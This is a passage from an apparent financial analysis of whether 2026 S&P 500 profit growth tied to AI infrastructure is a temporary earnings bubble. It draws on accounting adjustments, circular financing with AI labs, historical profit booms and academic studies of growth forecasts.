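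In the second quarter, growth in S&P 500 earnings was 20 percentage points higher with the gains than without them. Amazon's and Alphabet's gains that quarter totalled $152 billion before tax and about $117 billion after tax. The after-tax figure is about 20% of the roughly $585 billion that S&P 500 companies earned in an average quarter of 2025. These two companies alone therefore account for the whole gap, though the figures are too rough for the match to be taken as exact.

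The 36% figure almost certainly includes the gains, although EconoTimes reported that it leaves them out. If it did leave them out, earnings would have to grow by just over 40% in the second half of the year, and even Deutsche Bank's optimistic strategists expected about 30% for the third quarter.

Both forecasts are about $415 a share for 2027, which makes sense if Goldman forecasts no further gains that year. Snider's growth rates imply that EPS without gains was about $270 in 2025, $5 less than EPS with gains. That difference is plausible because Amazon and Alphabet had $20 billion of gains in that year's third quarter alone, worth about $2 a share after tax.

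The $23 difference in 2026, between $374 and $351, amounts to nearly $200 billion after tax. The gains and losses described above, for Amazon in the first half and Alphabet in the second and third quarters, add up to about $124 billion, just under two thirds of that. Gains in other quarters and at other shareholders in AI companies probably account for the rest, though Goldman may also have revised its forecast slightly between November and December.

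The 18% figure is the better guide to how Goldman expects business to go in 2027. The slowdown to 11% comes partly from comparing 2027 with a year that included a windfall. If the labs' rising value produces another gain in the fourth quarter, the 2026 figure will rise and 2027 growth will look even weaker, without any change in what companies sell.

### When a supplier funds its customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $6 billion profit and owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But it has $4 billion less cash, because it has in effect traded chips that cost $4 billion for the shares. This may be an excellent bargain if the lab succeeds, but if the lab fails,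 the chipmaker writes off the $10 billion and has lost $4 billion overall, despite the profit it reported earlier.

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic has the same structure:

| Step | What Amazon records |
|---|---|
| Amazon buys a stake in Anthropic | Cash leaves and an investment takes its place, with no revenue or expense |
| Anthropic rents computing from AWS | Revenue, of which AWS as a whole kept 39% as operating profit in the second quarter |
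| Other investors pay more for Anthropic's shares | A gain in non-operating income |

Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, non-marketable investments and similar items in the first half of 2026, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier. That total covers more than AI labs, but it gives an idea of how much money was going out. Anthropic, in turn, has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over the coming years, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made multi-year commitments to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

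Whether AWS's sale reflects demand from outside the circle depends on where Anthropic gets the money. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and made an operating profit, so its revenue would have covered all the computing it used even if Amazon had invested nothing. In the third quarter it made a small loss, but revenue still covered 97% of its costs. The arrangement is circular in form, but outsiders supplied nearly all the money for the computing Anthropic used.

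OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, by contrast, covered about 48% of its costs before stock-based pay, and investors covered the rest. When those investors also sell OpenAI computing or chips, about half of the sale isn't backed by outside demand. Some of the businesses that buy AI are themselves start-ups that depend on venture capital, so even Anthropic's 97% somewhat overstates outside demand.

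Circular revenue adds little to suppliers' profits compared with the gains on their stakes in AI companies. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing from all its suppliers in the second quarter. If all of it had gone to AWS, it would have made up 13% of AWS's revenue and, at AWS's usual margin, produced $2.2 billion of operating profit. Amazon's investment gains that quarter, mainly on Anthropic, were about 24 times as large. Circular revenue is a greater concern for future years, because Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers far exceed its present revenue. If Anthropic pays for these with new investment rather than sales, more of the suppliers' revenue will be circular than in 2026.

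Nvidia has also invested in AI labs, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission is reportedly examining its accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes the inquiry as at an early stage, and The Wall Street Journal could not establish its precise focus. Until more is known, the inquiry, which may end without charges, is a reason for caution about Nvidia's reported profits but not evidence that circular financing inflated them.

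### How much of the 2026 surge is accounting?

Including gains, Goldman's figure for 2026 EPS is $374, which is $99 higher than the figure for 2025. The estimates so far can also be expressed in dollars per share.

| Adjustment | Reduction in 2026 EPS |
|---|---|
| Leave out gains on stakes | about $23 |
| Write off servers over three years instead of six | about $9 |
| Write off servers over five years instead of six | about $2 |
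| Leave out profit on computing that OpenAI's investors paid for | less than $1 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI's computing bill is $10 billion a quarter, that investors' money covers 52% of it, and that the suppliers earn the same profit margin as AWS. If every payment by both OpenAI and Anthropic were circular, the reduction would still be only about $2.50. This leaves out the chipmakers' profit on equipment that cloud companies bought to serve the labs. Those sales were not circular, because the cloud companies used their own or borrowed money, but they may not buy such equipment again if the labs can't pay them.

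Some of these effects were already present in 2025, so they explain less of the increase than they appear to in the table. Gains on stakes account for about $18 of the $99 increase, a little under a fifth, and assuming three-year lives would remove about another $6. With the harshest adjustment in every case, EPS would rise from about $267 in 2025 to about $341 in 2026. That is growth of 28%, compared with the 30% that Snider reports after leaving out the gains.

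Accounting therefore can't explain most of the surge, even if Burry is right about server lives. The remaining growth comes largely from chip and equipment makers, whose customers have mostly paid for what they received. Like the memory-chip maker in the earlier example, these companies can record every sale correctly and still earn far less once prices fall.

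## What happened after earlier profit booms

Around 2000, in 2006 and in 2018, companies in three industries reported very high profits that mostly disappeared within two or three years. Their P/Es near the top ranged from about 5 to more than 200, so investors could not have used a single P/E level to identify all of them.

One way to distinguish an earnings bubble from a valuation bubble is to calculate how much of the fall in price would have occurred if profit had stayed at its peak and only the P/E had returned to an ordinary level. The larger that share, the closer the case is to a pure valuation bubble.

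| | Peak yearly profit | P/E near the price peak | Profit afterwards | Fall in share price | Kind of bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (network equipment) | $2.7 billion, to July 2000 | about 220 | Loss of $1.0 billion, to July 2001 | 89% | Mostly valuation |
| Lucent (telecom equipment) | $4.8 billion, to September 1999 | 55–75 | Loss of $16.2 billion, to September 2001 | about 99% | Both |
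| Citigroup (bank) | $21.5 billion, 2006 | 13 | Loss of $27.7 billion, 2008 | 98% | Earnings |
| Micron (memory chips) | $14.1 billion, to August 2018 | about 5 | $2.7 billion, to August 2020 | a little over 50% | Earnings |

### Cisco and Lucent

Cisco's shares peaked at about $80 in March 2000. Its profit for that financial year was 36 cents a share, or 53 cents before the costs of buying other companies. Even using the higher figure, investors were paying about 150 times earnings. If Cisco had kept earning 53 cents a share and its price had dropped to 20 times earnings, the shares would have cost $10.60, a fall of 87%. They actually fell 89%, to $8.60 in October 2002.

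Cisco's loss in 2001 therefore had almost no bearing on how badly shareholders eventually did. In the year to July 2004, Cisco earned $4.4 billion, more than in the boom on either measure, yet its shares didn't get back to $80 until December 2025. Nvidia is usually compared to Cisco because both sold the essential equipment of their day, but Cisco is a poor example of an earnings bubble.

Lucent is a better one. Its shares reached about $84 in December 1999, which was 55 times that year's profit, or about 75 times without a one-off accounting gain. A return to a P/E of 20 would have cost shareholders roughly 65–75%. The rest of the fall, from somewhere between $20 and $30 to less than $1, happened because there was no longer any profit to value. (Shareholders also received shares in two businesses that Lucent spun off, so they lost slightly less than the share price suggests.)

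Part of Lucent's profit had come from customers it was lending to. By late 2000 it had promised them up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a fifth of its yearly sales. One borrower, the young telephone company Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. When such customers failed, Lucent lost their future orders and the money for equipment it had already counted as sold. US regulators later charged the company with improperly recording $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, so some of the profit had been false even under the accounting rules.

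### Banks at 13 times earnings

Citigroup ended 2006 at $55.70 a share, 13 times its earnings of $4.31. That ratio was too low to look like a valuation bubble. In March 2009 the shares closed at $1.02.

The whole industry's profits had the same weakness. Insured US banks and savings institutions earned a record of about $145 billion in 2006, about $100 billion in 2007 and less than $20 billion in 2008. From 2006 to 2008, the amount they set aside for bad loans rose from about $30 billion to about $175 billion, an increase as large as their entire 2006 profit. The loans had looked profitable because borrowers could refinance or sell while house prices rose, which they did partly because banks were lending so freely. Berezin was right to choose banks as his example of an earnings bubble with a low P/E.

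Borrowing made the collapse much larger, though. Citigroup had about $120 billion of shareholders' money and $1.9 trillion of assets, so a fall of about 6% in the value of those assets would wipe out the shareholders. Chipmakers have far less debt. Investors could not have told Citigroup and JPMorgan apart by their P/Es, because JPMorgan's was also about 12. JPMorgan's shares fell 70%, but by 2010 the bank was earning more than it had in 2007.

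The banks' example also shows how a fall in one sector's profits can affect a whole index. Financial companies earned more than a quarter of S&P 500 profits before the crisis, close to the 29% estimated earlier for AI infrastructure companies in 2027. The index's operating EPS then fell by more than half between mid-2007 and 2009. A deep recession caused much of that decline, and a fall in AI spending would not necessarily cause one.

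### Memory chips in 2018

Micron made a small loss in its 2016 financial year and a profit of $14.1 billion two years later, as demand from data centres and phones outgrew supply and memory prices rose sharply. By 2020 its revenue had fallen 30% and its profit 81%. Operating profit at the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix fell 87% in 2019 alone.

The memory slump began in late 2018, well before the recession of early 2020, and no major customer had failed. The large cloud companies, already very rich, had bought more memory than they needed and drew down their inventories before ordering more. This episode is probably the closest match to the present worry, because some of the same companies are buying the same product, again during a shortage.

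It was also the mildest case for shareholders. Micron's shares fell from about $62 in May 2018 to about $29 that December. Investors had paid only about 5 times peak earnings because they expected prices to drop (the Molodovsky effect), so they lost a little over half their money when profits fell by about 80%. Even that low P/E was too high in the short run, since the May 2018 price was 26 times 2020 earnings of $2.37 a share.

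Micron's shares were almost back at their old peak by February 2020, when quarterly profit was near its lowest. In the next cycle they halved during 2022 and began to recover before the company reported its largest quarterly loss, in early 2023. This fits Berezin's warning that share prices turn before profits do, and shows that it applies to recoveries too.

### Booms that did not end in collapse

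Lists of famous collapses leave out profit booms that mostly lasted, such as Apple's. In September 2012 Apple's shares cost about $702, or 16 times earnings, and investors began to doubt that it could keep such high margins on the iPhone. The shares fell 44% over the next seven months. Earnings per share fell only 10% in the following year, and by 2015 Apple's total profit was 28% higher than in 2012.

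ExxonMobil's high profits were temporary, but its share price hardly moved when they fell. The oil company earned $13.26 a share in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and $7.84 in 2024, a fall of 41%. Between the ends of those two years, the share price slipped only from $110 to about $108. Investors had been paying just 8 times peak earnings, a price that did not depend on the windfall continuing.

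Nvidia's earnings fell 55% in the year to January 2023 as demand for gaming chips dropped after the pandemic. Its shares, which had traded at nearly 90 times earnings, lost two thirds of their value. Profit then rose almost sevenfold in a single year because of AI. An investor who correctly judged the gaming boom to be temporary and stayed away afterwards would have missed one of the largest gains in stock market history.

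These cases are all memorable, so they can't show how often booms end badly. Studies of whole industries and thousands of companies are better for that.

### What shipowners got wrong

The closest academic parallel to an earnings bubble comes from cargo shipping. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal, iron ore and grain, over roughly 35 years from the mid-1970s. Ships suit this kind of study because owners hire them out at published rates and trade them second-hand, which lets researchers calculate what someone earned by buying a ship, renting it out and selling it later.

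The two economists tested whether conditions at the time of purchase predicted that return. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand prices were high and owners ordered many new vessels. That investment brought earnings back down, and people who had bought ships while earnings were high got low returns.

An invented ship shows how the mistake works. It has 15 years left and normally earns 10 a year, but a boom has raised its earnings to 30. Leaving out interest, its value depends on how long the boom lasts:

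| Expected earnings | Value of the ship | Value divided by current earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No boom: 10 a year for 15 years | 150 | 15 |
| 30 a year for two years, then 10 | 190 | 6.3 |
| 30 a year for six years, then 10 | 270 | 9 |

Suppose buyers pay 270 for a ship because they expect six good years, but new ships arrive after two. They get back 190 and lose 30% of their money. The ship was worth about 6 times its earnings when they bought it. They paid 9 times, which looked cheap because the usual multiple is 15. A chipmaker's below-average P/E could reflect the same error.

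Greenwood and Hanson argue that experienced shipowners pay too much because they make two mistakes. They assume that a rise in demand will last longer than it does, and they partly ignore that every rival can see the same high rates and is ordering ships too. In the working paper, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) found that a model fit the data only if it included both mistakes.

A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, tried to repeat the test on container ships. It also found that investors expected earnings to fall back much less than they did. It rejected the idea that owners neglect their competitors, because the link between investment and later returns was not statistically significant. A master's thesis is a weak source, and failing to detect an effect in one sample doesn't show that there is none. But a few large lines dominate container shipping,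 so each may find it easier to keep track of what its rivals are building.

The AI companies most like shipowners are those that rent out computing, such as the hyperscalers and CoreWeave, and the memory makers that build new factories. Nvidia is more like a shipyard, which profits greatly while owners are ordering and suffers when they stop. It has fewer serious competitors than most shipyards, which should help its margins but not the number of orders.

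The study also suggests why the hyperscalers' usual reassurance, that demand exceeds supply, may not protect their later earnings. Microsoft's finance chief said this in October, and she and her counterparts at other cloud companies can say it truthfully. But each company may be ordering enough equipment to meet the whole shortage by itself, and what a data centre earns in 2028 will depend on how much capacity all of them have opened by then.

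### How rarely fast growth lasts

Ship earnings tend to fall back after a boom, but shipping is only one industry. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) studied nearly the whole US stock market from 1951 to 1998, an average of about 2,900 companies a year. They measured growth per share, assuming that shareholders reinvested their dividends, which makes the growth rates somewhat higher than those calculated the usual way.

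Only about 10% of companies grew by more than 18% a year for ten years. Among large companies, the cutoff for the fastest 10% was about 16% a year. Over five years, the fastest 10% of large companies increased their profits by at least 21.3% a year, and the fastest 2% by at least 37.2%.

Current forecasts look ambitious against that record. The long-term forecast for the S&P 500 that Lamont highlighted, 20.2% a year, would require the index to grow about as fast as the best tenth of large companies did in the past. For AI infrastructure companies, the consensus forecast of 106%, 54% and 26% annual growth would quadruple profits in three years. If profits then stayed flat for two years, the five-year growth rate would still be 32% a year. Between 2% and 10% of large companies in the study grew that fast, and the AI infrastructure companies would have to do so as a group.

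Chan and colleagues also tested whether growth persists. They counted how many companies beat the median growth rate five years in a row. If beating the median each year were as random as a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would do so.

| Five years in a row above the median | All companies | Technology and drug companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Operating income before depreciation | 3.6% | 5.3% |
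| Net income before one-off items | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Sales growth clearly persists, but profit growth shows almost no persistence. A company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or offering easier credit, and both reduce profit. The technology figures exaggerate persistence because the study compares technology companies with a median that includes slow-growing businesses such as utilities, and because it counts only companies that survived.

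When profit growth doesn't persist, a company whose profit has tripled should be expected to keep the gain and grow at an ordinary rate from its new level. That is a weaker conclusion than an earnings bubble, which this evidence is often taken to support. The evidence favors Snider's view that growth will slow over the view that profits will collapse.

Investors would be disappointed even if AI infrastructure companies' profits grew at an ordinary rate. In the earlier estimate, which sets all S&P 500 profits in 2025 at 100, these companies earn 29 in 2026 and, under the consensus forecast, 57 in 2028. If their profits grew 10% a year instead, roughly the median in the study, they would earn 35 in 2028. Index profits would then be 12% below the consensus, at about $438 a share rather than $499, even though no company's profit had fallen.

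### Forecasts that were too high

To test whether analysts know which companies will be the exceptions, Chan and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by analysts' long-term growth forecasts, from 1982 onwards. The table shows figures for the median company in the lowest and highest groups.

| Yearly profit growth | Lowest forecasts | Highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6.0% | 22.4% |
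| Achieved in the first year | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| Achieved in the second year | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Achieved over three years | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| Achieved over five years | 2.0% | 9.5% |

The rows cover different sets of surviving companies, so they don't compound exactly. Analysts identified the faster growers and were not far off for the first year or two, but over five years the companies they expected to grow fastest grew less than half as much as forecast. The true result was probably worse, because 38% of them dropped out of the sample between the first year and the fifth.

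For AI shares, this suggests that the consensus forecast for 2027 is more reliable than the one for 2028, the year on which Goldman also disagrees with other analysts. High share prices are not a much better guide to lasting growth than analysts' forecasts. Chen (2017), in *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?*, found that companies whose shares were expensive relative to book value did not go on to increase their cash flows substantially faster than companies with cheap shares.

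Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues examined what such errors cost investors in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019). Each December from 1981 to 2015, they ranked US companies by analysts' forecasts of profit growth and compared the top and bottom tenths, each about 230 companies. Shares in the bottom tenth returned 15% over the following year, and those in the top tenth returned 3%. Analysts expected profits in the top tenth to grow by an average of 38% a year, but the group's average earnings per share rose about 9% a year over the next three years, from $0.16 to $0.21.

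Their explanation is that people overreact to real news. A sensible forecaster who sees a surprise in a company's earnings treats part of it as lasting and the rest as luck:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (1+\theta) \times \text{surprise}$$

$K$ is the share of the surprise that usually lasts, and $\theta$ measures the overreaction, which is zero for a sensible forecaster. Suppose analysts expected growth of 10%, the company grew by 30%, and a quarter of such a surprise usually lasts. Their growth forecast should rise by 5 points, to 15%. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react about twice as strongly as they should, which would raise the forecast to 20%.

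In this account, analysts were right that the group with the highest forecasts included more future stars, but they overestimated how many. The typical company in that group was small and less than seven years old, and 31% of the group were losing money, so the result is weak evidence about Nvidia or Broadcom, which are among the largest and most profitable companies in the world.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to the whole index in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, part of the line of research on which Lamont's warning rests. They found that long-term growth forecasts for S&P 500 companies explained 25% of the variation in the market's return over the next five years, with high forecasts followed by low returns. Forecasts of the next year's profit explained only 3%, and low returns did not follow high ones. The long-term forecast of 20.2% is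 therefore a more worrying sign than the high forecast for the next twelve months.

In the same paper, the ordinary price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio alone explained just 7% of the variation in five-year returns, while the price-to-dividend ratio explained 48%. Companies usually keep dividends steadier than profits, so temporary swings in earnings distort the dividend ratio much less. That is a good reason not to take much comfort from a forward P/E of 17.7.

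However, the sample contains fewer than eight separate five-year periods, one of which includes the dot-com bubble. It has 409 monthly observations, but five-year returns measured a month apart overlap almost entirely.

Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, found the result fragile. They extended the data to December 2022 and added CAPE as a second predictor. Growth forecasts then did little to improve on CAPE's predictions of future returns. In tests of forecasts made after mid-2007 using only information available at the time, long-term growth expectations had some predictive power, but only over short periods.

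Their criticism weakens the case for using growth forecasts to time the market, but it doesn't change the finding by Chan and colleagues and by Bordalo and colleagues that the forecasts were too high on average. Investors can still use CAPE, but it was hardly more encouraging in November 2026. In Iachan and Riva's data, which cover more companies than the S&P 500, the long-term growth forecast averaged 13.5% and exceeded 18% in only about one month in twenty.

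### What is different now

Lucent's customers included many start-ups that relied on borrowed money, and even the giant WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Most of today's equipment goes to companies with enormous profits from advertising, software and online shopping. That makes unpaid bills much less likely, although OpenAI and CoreWeave look more like the customers of 2000. But rich customers can still cut their orders. The cloud companies that bought less memory in 2018 could easily have afforded more chips but didn't need them.

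There is also much less idle capacity than in the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Most of it was still dark when the boom ended. Cloud companies in 2026 can't open data centres fast enough, and shortages of memory, power and permits limit how much they can overbuild in any one year. This difference is probably the best reason to expect a longer boom.

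Suppliers can also misjudge demand during a shortage. Cisco couldn't get enough components in 2000, so it promised its suppliers large purchases in advance, while its customers ordered more than they needed to be sure of some deliveries. In early 2001 Cisco's sales dropped 30% from one quarter to the next, and it wrote off $2.2 billion of surplus parts. AI suppliers' orders were also placed during a shortage, which makes them less reliable than they look.

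AI chips also become obsolete much faster than fibre, which hurts their owners but gives the sellers some protection. Suppose customers own equipment worth 300 and have been buying another 150 a year, then decide they have enough and only replace what wears out.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly replacement | Fall in the sellers' orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60 | 60% |
| 10 years | 30 | 80% |
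| 20 years | 15 | 90% |

The table assumes that equal amounts wear out each year. After a boom most of the equipment is new, so orders could fall further at first and recover later. Chipmakers would probably wait less than the decade it took for customers of fibre-optic equipment makers to come back. But a 60% fall in orders would exceed any spending cut in the earlier scenarios for 2028, and Micron's profit fell by 81% when its revenue fell by only 30%.

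## Whether share prices already allow for lower profits

In August Oppenheimer wrote that investors had already marked down some technology shares because they doubted the companies' profits. Since October investors have marked those shares down much further, although profits have kept rising. Either investors have begun to allow for an earnings bubble, or they have become too pessimistic about profits that will last.

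### From the October record to early December

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite, which holds more technology companies, at a record 27,599.79. Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion. The broadening of the rally that Oppenheimer had welcomed in August was already reversing, and a UBS strategist warned that day that it had narrowed.

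The index declined gradually at first, falling on five of the next six trading days. It dropped 1.1% on 14 October after a report of faster inflation, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). On 20 October nine of the index's eleven sectors rose while technology barely moved. One strategist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026) said investors were moving out of AI shares and into areas that had done better recently.

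On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Nvidia dropped 9.3%, its rival AMD 17.3%, and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet between 2% and 4% each, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) links the fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed curbs on data centres. The elections are probably only part of the explanation, because investors knew most of the results the day before, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3%.

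The S&P 500 had climbed back to about 7,560 by 13 November, but then lost 5.1% in four days. The selling continued even though Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue had doubled, and demand for Anthropic's newly listed shares was strong on 19 November. Shares outside AI fell too. More than 90% of S&P 500 companies fell on the 19th, and the Dow lost more than the Nasdaq over those four days, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

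Investors returned after Thanksgiving to buy at lower prices, though the S&P 500 was still on course for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The recovery continued until 3 December. The next day AI shares fell again after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and the index finished the week almost unchanged. The 4 December closes come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and adding back that day's losses gives the 3 December closes.

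| Close | S&P 500 | Below its record | Nasdaq Composite below its record | S&P 500 forward P/E at a fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | | | 18.8 |
| 20 October | 7,712.57 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 18.6 |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | 5.9% | 11.9% | 17.7 |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 17.3 |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 12.6% | 17.6 |
| 3 December | 7,405.98 | 5.3% | 10.2% | 17.8 |
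| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 12.4% | 17.6 |

The last column divides each close by about $415 a share, the profit forecast implied by the 5 November P/E of 17.7. The true P/E in early October was probably slightly higher than shown, around 19, because the forecast was a little lower then.

### Most of the fall in P/E came before the peak

Share prices rose 7% and earnings forecasts rose 34% between January and 5 November, so the index must have started the year at about 22 times forward earnings. The multiple had fallen to about 19 by the record high in October and was 17.6 on 4 December. More than two thirds of the year's fall in P/E therefore happened while share prices were rising.

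The P/E has fallen by 20% in total, from 22 to 17.6. Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman thought that was the most it could fall in a major slowdown of AI investment, and no such slowdown has happened. But investors may have had another reason to pay less for profits. The Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates, which can increase the return investors require. In the dividend discount model, a company that pays out half its profit and grows by 5.5% a year is worth 20 times earnings if investors require an 8% return. If they require 8.5%, it is worth 16.7 times earnings, or 17% less.

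Interest rates are a much poorer explanation for what happened after 6 October. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from at least 5.28% on that date to 5.02% on 4 December, which by the same formula should have raised P/Es a little.

Profits don't explain the autumn fall in share prices either. S&P 500 EPS was 37% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, more than the roughly 30% growth that Deutsche Bank's strategists had expected. AI infrastructure companies' shares had lost 22% since the peak, while the rest of the index had gained 7%. Those two price changes can't both describe the whole index since 6 October, because the S&P 500 was at least 5% below its record at every close in the table from 5 November onwards, which would require AI infrastructure companies to make up more than two fifths of its value. The "rest" may leave out the hyperscalers, or the 22% may be measured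 from an earlier peak in AI shares. If AI infrastructure companies were a quarter of the index and fell 22%, the other companies' shares together were roughly flat in early December.

Their forward P/E fell by more than the 22% drop in their price, because the earnings forecast it uses always covers the next twelve months. In early October that meant three months of 2026 and nine of 2027, and by early December it meant one month and eleven. Analysts expect these companies to earn 54% more in 2027 than in 2026, so the shift alone raises the forecast by about 6.5%. With the price 22% lower and the forecast 6.5% higher, the P/E is about 27% lower. For the other companies, a 7% gain in price means a P/E between 5% and 6% higher.

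How large a fall in profits this allows for depends on how expensive the shares were initially. The next table assumes that investors would consider 20 times earnings a fair price once profits had settled at a sustainable level.

| Forward P/E at the peak | Forward P/E after the fall | Drop in profit, from the forecast, that the new price allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.3 | 8% |
| 20 | 14.6 | 27% |
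| 17 | 12.4 | 38% |

Nvidia probably belongs towards the bottom of that range. Its record value, which Stanciuc gives as $5.7 trillion, is about 22 times its latest quarterly profit multiplied by four. Analysts expect its profit to grow, so its forward P/E at that value was lower. In the 2028 scenarios, the sellers' profits fell by 17% if spending stopped growing and margins narrowed, and by 53% if spending dropped 30% and margins fell to 40%. On that comparison, the December prices of AI infrastructure shares allow for a disappointing 2028 but not for a slump.

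### The reading in which investors have seen through the profits

The losses support this reading. On 5 November Nvidia and AMD each fell more than twice as far as any of the four big companies that buy AI equipment, as one would expect if investors feared fewer orders. If investors had decided that AI was worthless, those four companies ought to have fallen nearly as much, since they own the data centres. According to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), the S&P 500 dropped 1.5% on 4 December even though more of its shares rose than fell, and the deeper worry is whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the investment.

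Investors normally have a reason to buy when a company doubles its revenue, as Nvidia did. If the market falls anyway, they have probably shifted their attention from this year's orders to those in 2028.

AI infrastructure shares have also fallen by more than 20%, the usual definition of a bear market, with unemployment at only 4%. In the outlook for 2026 that Goldman Sachs quotes, Oppenheimer called a large setback without a recession "unusual", but he meant the whole market, where the largest fall at any close in the table was 8.2%. One would expect an earnings bubble in a single industry to cause a large setback in only that part of the market, as has happened here.

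Some of the losses are poor evidence, however. The broad selling of 16–19 November had little to do with chip margins in particular. Nvidia fell 7.8% on 4 December after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and a day after senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips that ended up in China. Neither problem bears on whether customers will keep buying AI equipment. AMD and Broadcom had neither problem and fell just as far that day, which suggests that the news about OpenAI mattered more.

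### The reading in which they have overreacted

Oppenheimer leans towards the second view. His November outlook, *Finding Value in Growth*, forecasts that profit growth will slow sharply almost everywhere in 2027, but it still recommends technology shares. 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026) reports that the large American hyperscalers traded at about 19.7 times forward earnings, a lower multiple than that of companies making food, soap and other consumer staples, whose shares investors usually buy for safety. Their net debt was far below the market average relative to shareholders' capital. Webindia123's *Global equities seen extending rally in 2027 despite sharp slowdown* (2026) puts global technology shares near the 20th percentile of their valuations over the past 20 years. HSBC has made a similar case.

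The two accounts give different growth rates for profits in 2026 and 2027:

| | 金融界 | Webindia123 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32%, then 16% | 36%, then 11% |
| Europe | 24%, then 8% | about 18%, then 7% |
| Japan | 22%, then 13% | 24%, then 9% |
| Asia (outside Japan in 金融界's figures) | 77%, then 30% | nearly 80%, then below 30% |

For American shares, the conflict makes little difference to forecast earnings in 2027. Starting from EPS of $275 in 2025, the first pair of growth rates leads to $421 and the second to $415. The strategists may have treated gains on stakes in AI labs differently in the two sets, as Goldman has in other forecasts.

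Oppenheimer can expect profit growth to halve and still recommend the shares because profits would keep rising. At the first pair of growth rates, a company that earned 100 in 2025 would earn 132 in 2026 and 153 in 2027. Goldman Sachs Asset Management, the bank's fund-management arm, writes in *Market Pulse* (2026) that markets "can rally for years past peak earnings growth". The late 1990s are an example, but not a reassuring one, because share prices eventually fell too, about three years after margins began to decline.

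Oppenheimer also expects investors to "seek companies that can sustain growth as it becomes more scarce". Investors have little reason to pay extra for a company growing by 15% when most companies' profits are rising by a third, but they have more reason when the average is 11%. This applies only to companies whose growth lasts, and in August he doubted that the technology sector's would.

A low enough price can make up for doubtful profits. ExxonMobil's shareholders, who had paid only 8 times peak earnings, lost almost nothing when its earnings fell 41%. At 19.7 times earnings, the hyperscalers are cheap compared with staples and their own past, but more expensive than the S&P 500 was on 5 November. If their profits grew by 10% a year for five years while the P/E fell to 16, the shares would gain 5.5% a year, barely more than the 5% that a ten-year government bond pays. If profits didn't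 grow and the P/E fell by the same amount, the shares would lose 19% in total over the five years. A shorter assumed life for servers might lower Amazon's operating income by at most 15%. If it lowered the hyperscalers' profits by that much, their current P/E would be about 23.

The hyperscalers are nonetheless the easiest part of his advice to reconcile with the August warning. They buy the equipment, so they would keep more cash if the capex boom ended, and much of their profit comes from advertising, software and shopping. The outlook also lists opportunities in South Korean memory makers and in optical networking, which connects the machines inside data centres. Those companies supply the boom, and memory profits are especially fragile. Goldman seems to recognise this tension, because it stays neutral on the Asian and emerging markets where memory shares have the most weight, which it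 considers too volatile.

In the forecasts 金融界 reports, profit growth also looks more dependent on AI in 2027 than in 2026. Hyperscaler capex contributes 12 of the 32 percentage points of S&P 500 profit growth in 2026, or 38%, and 9 of the 16 points in 2027, or 56%. Capex explains only 3 of the 16 points by which growth falls, although 金融界 calls peaking capex the core of the slowdown. The other 13 points have other causes, and Webindia123 mentions lower energy prices as one. An end to the AI boom would therefore slow profit growth beyond what Goldman expects for 2027.

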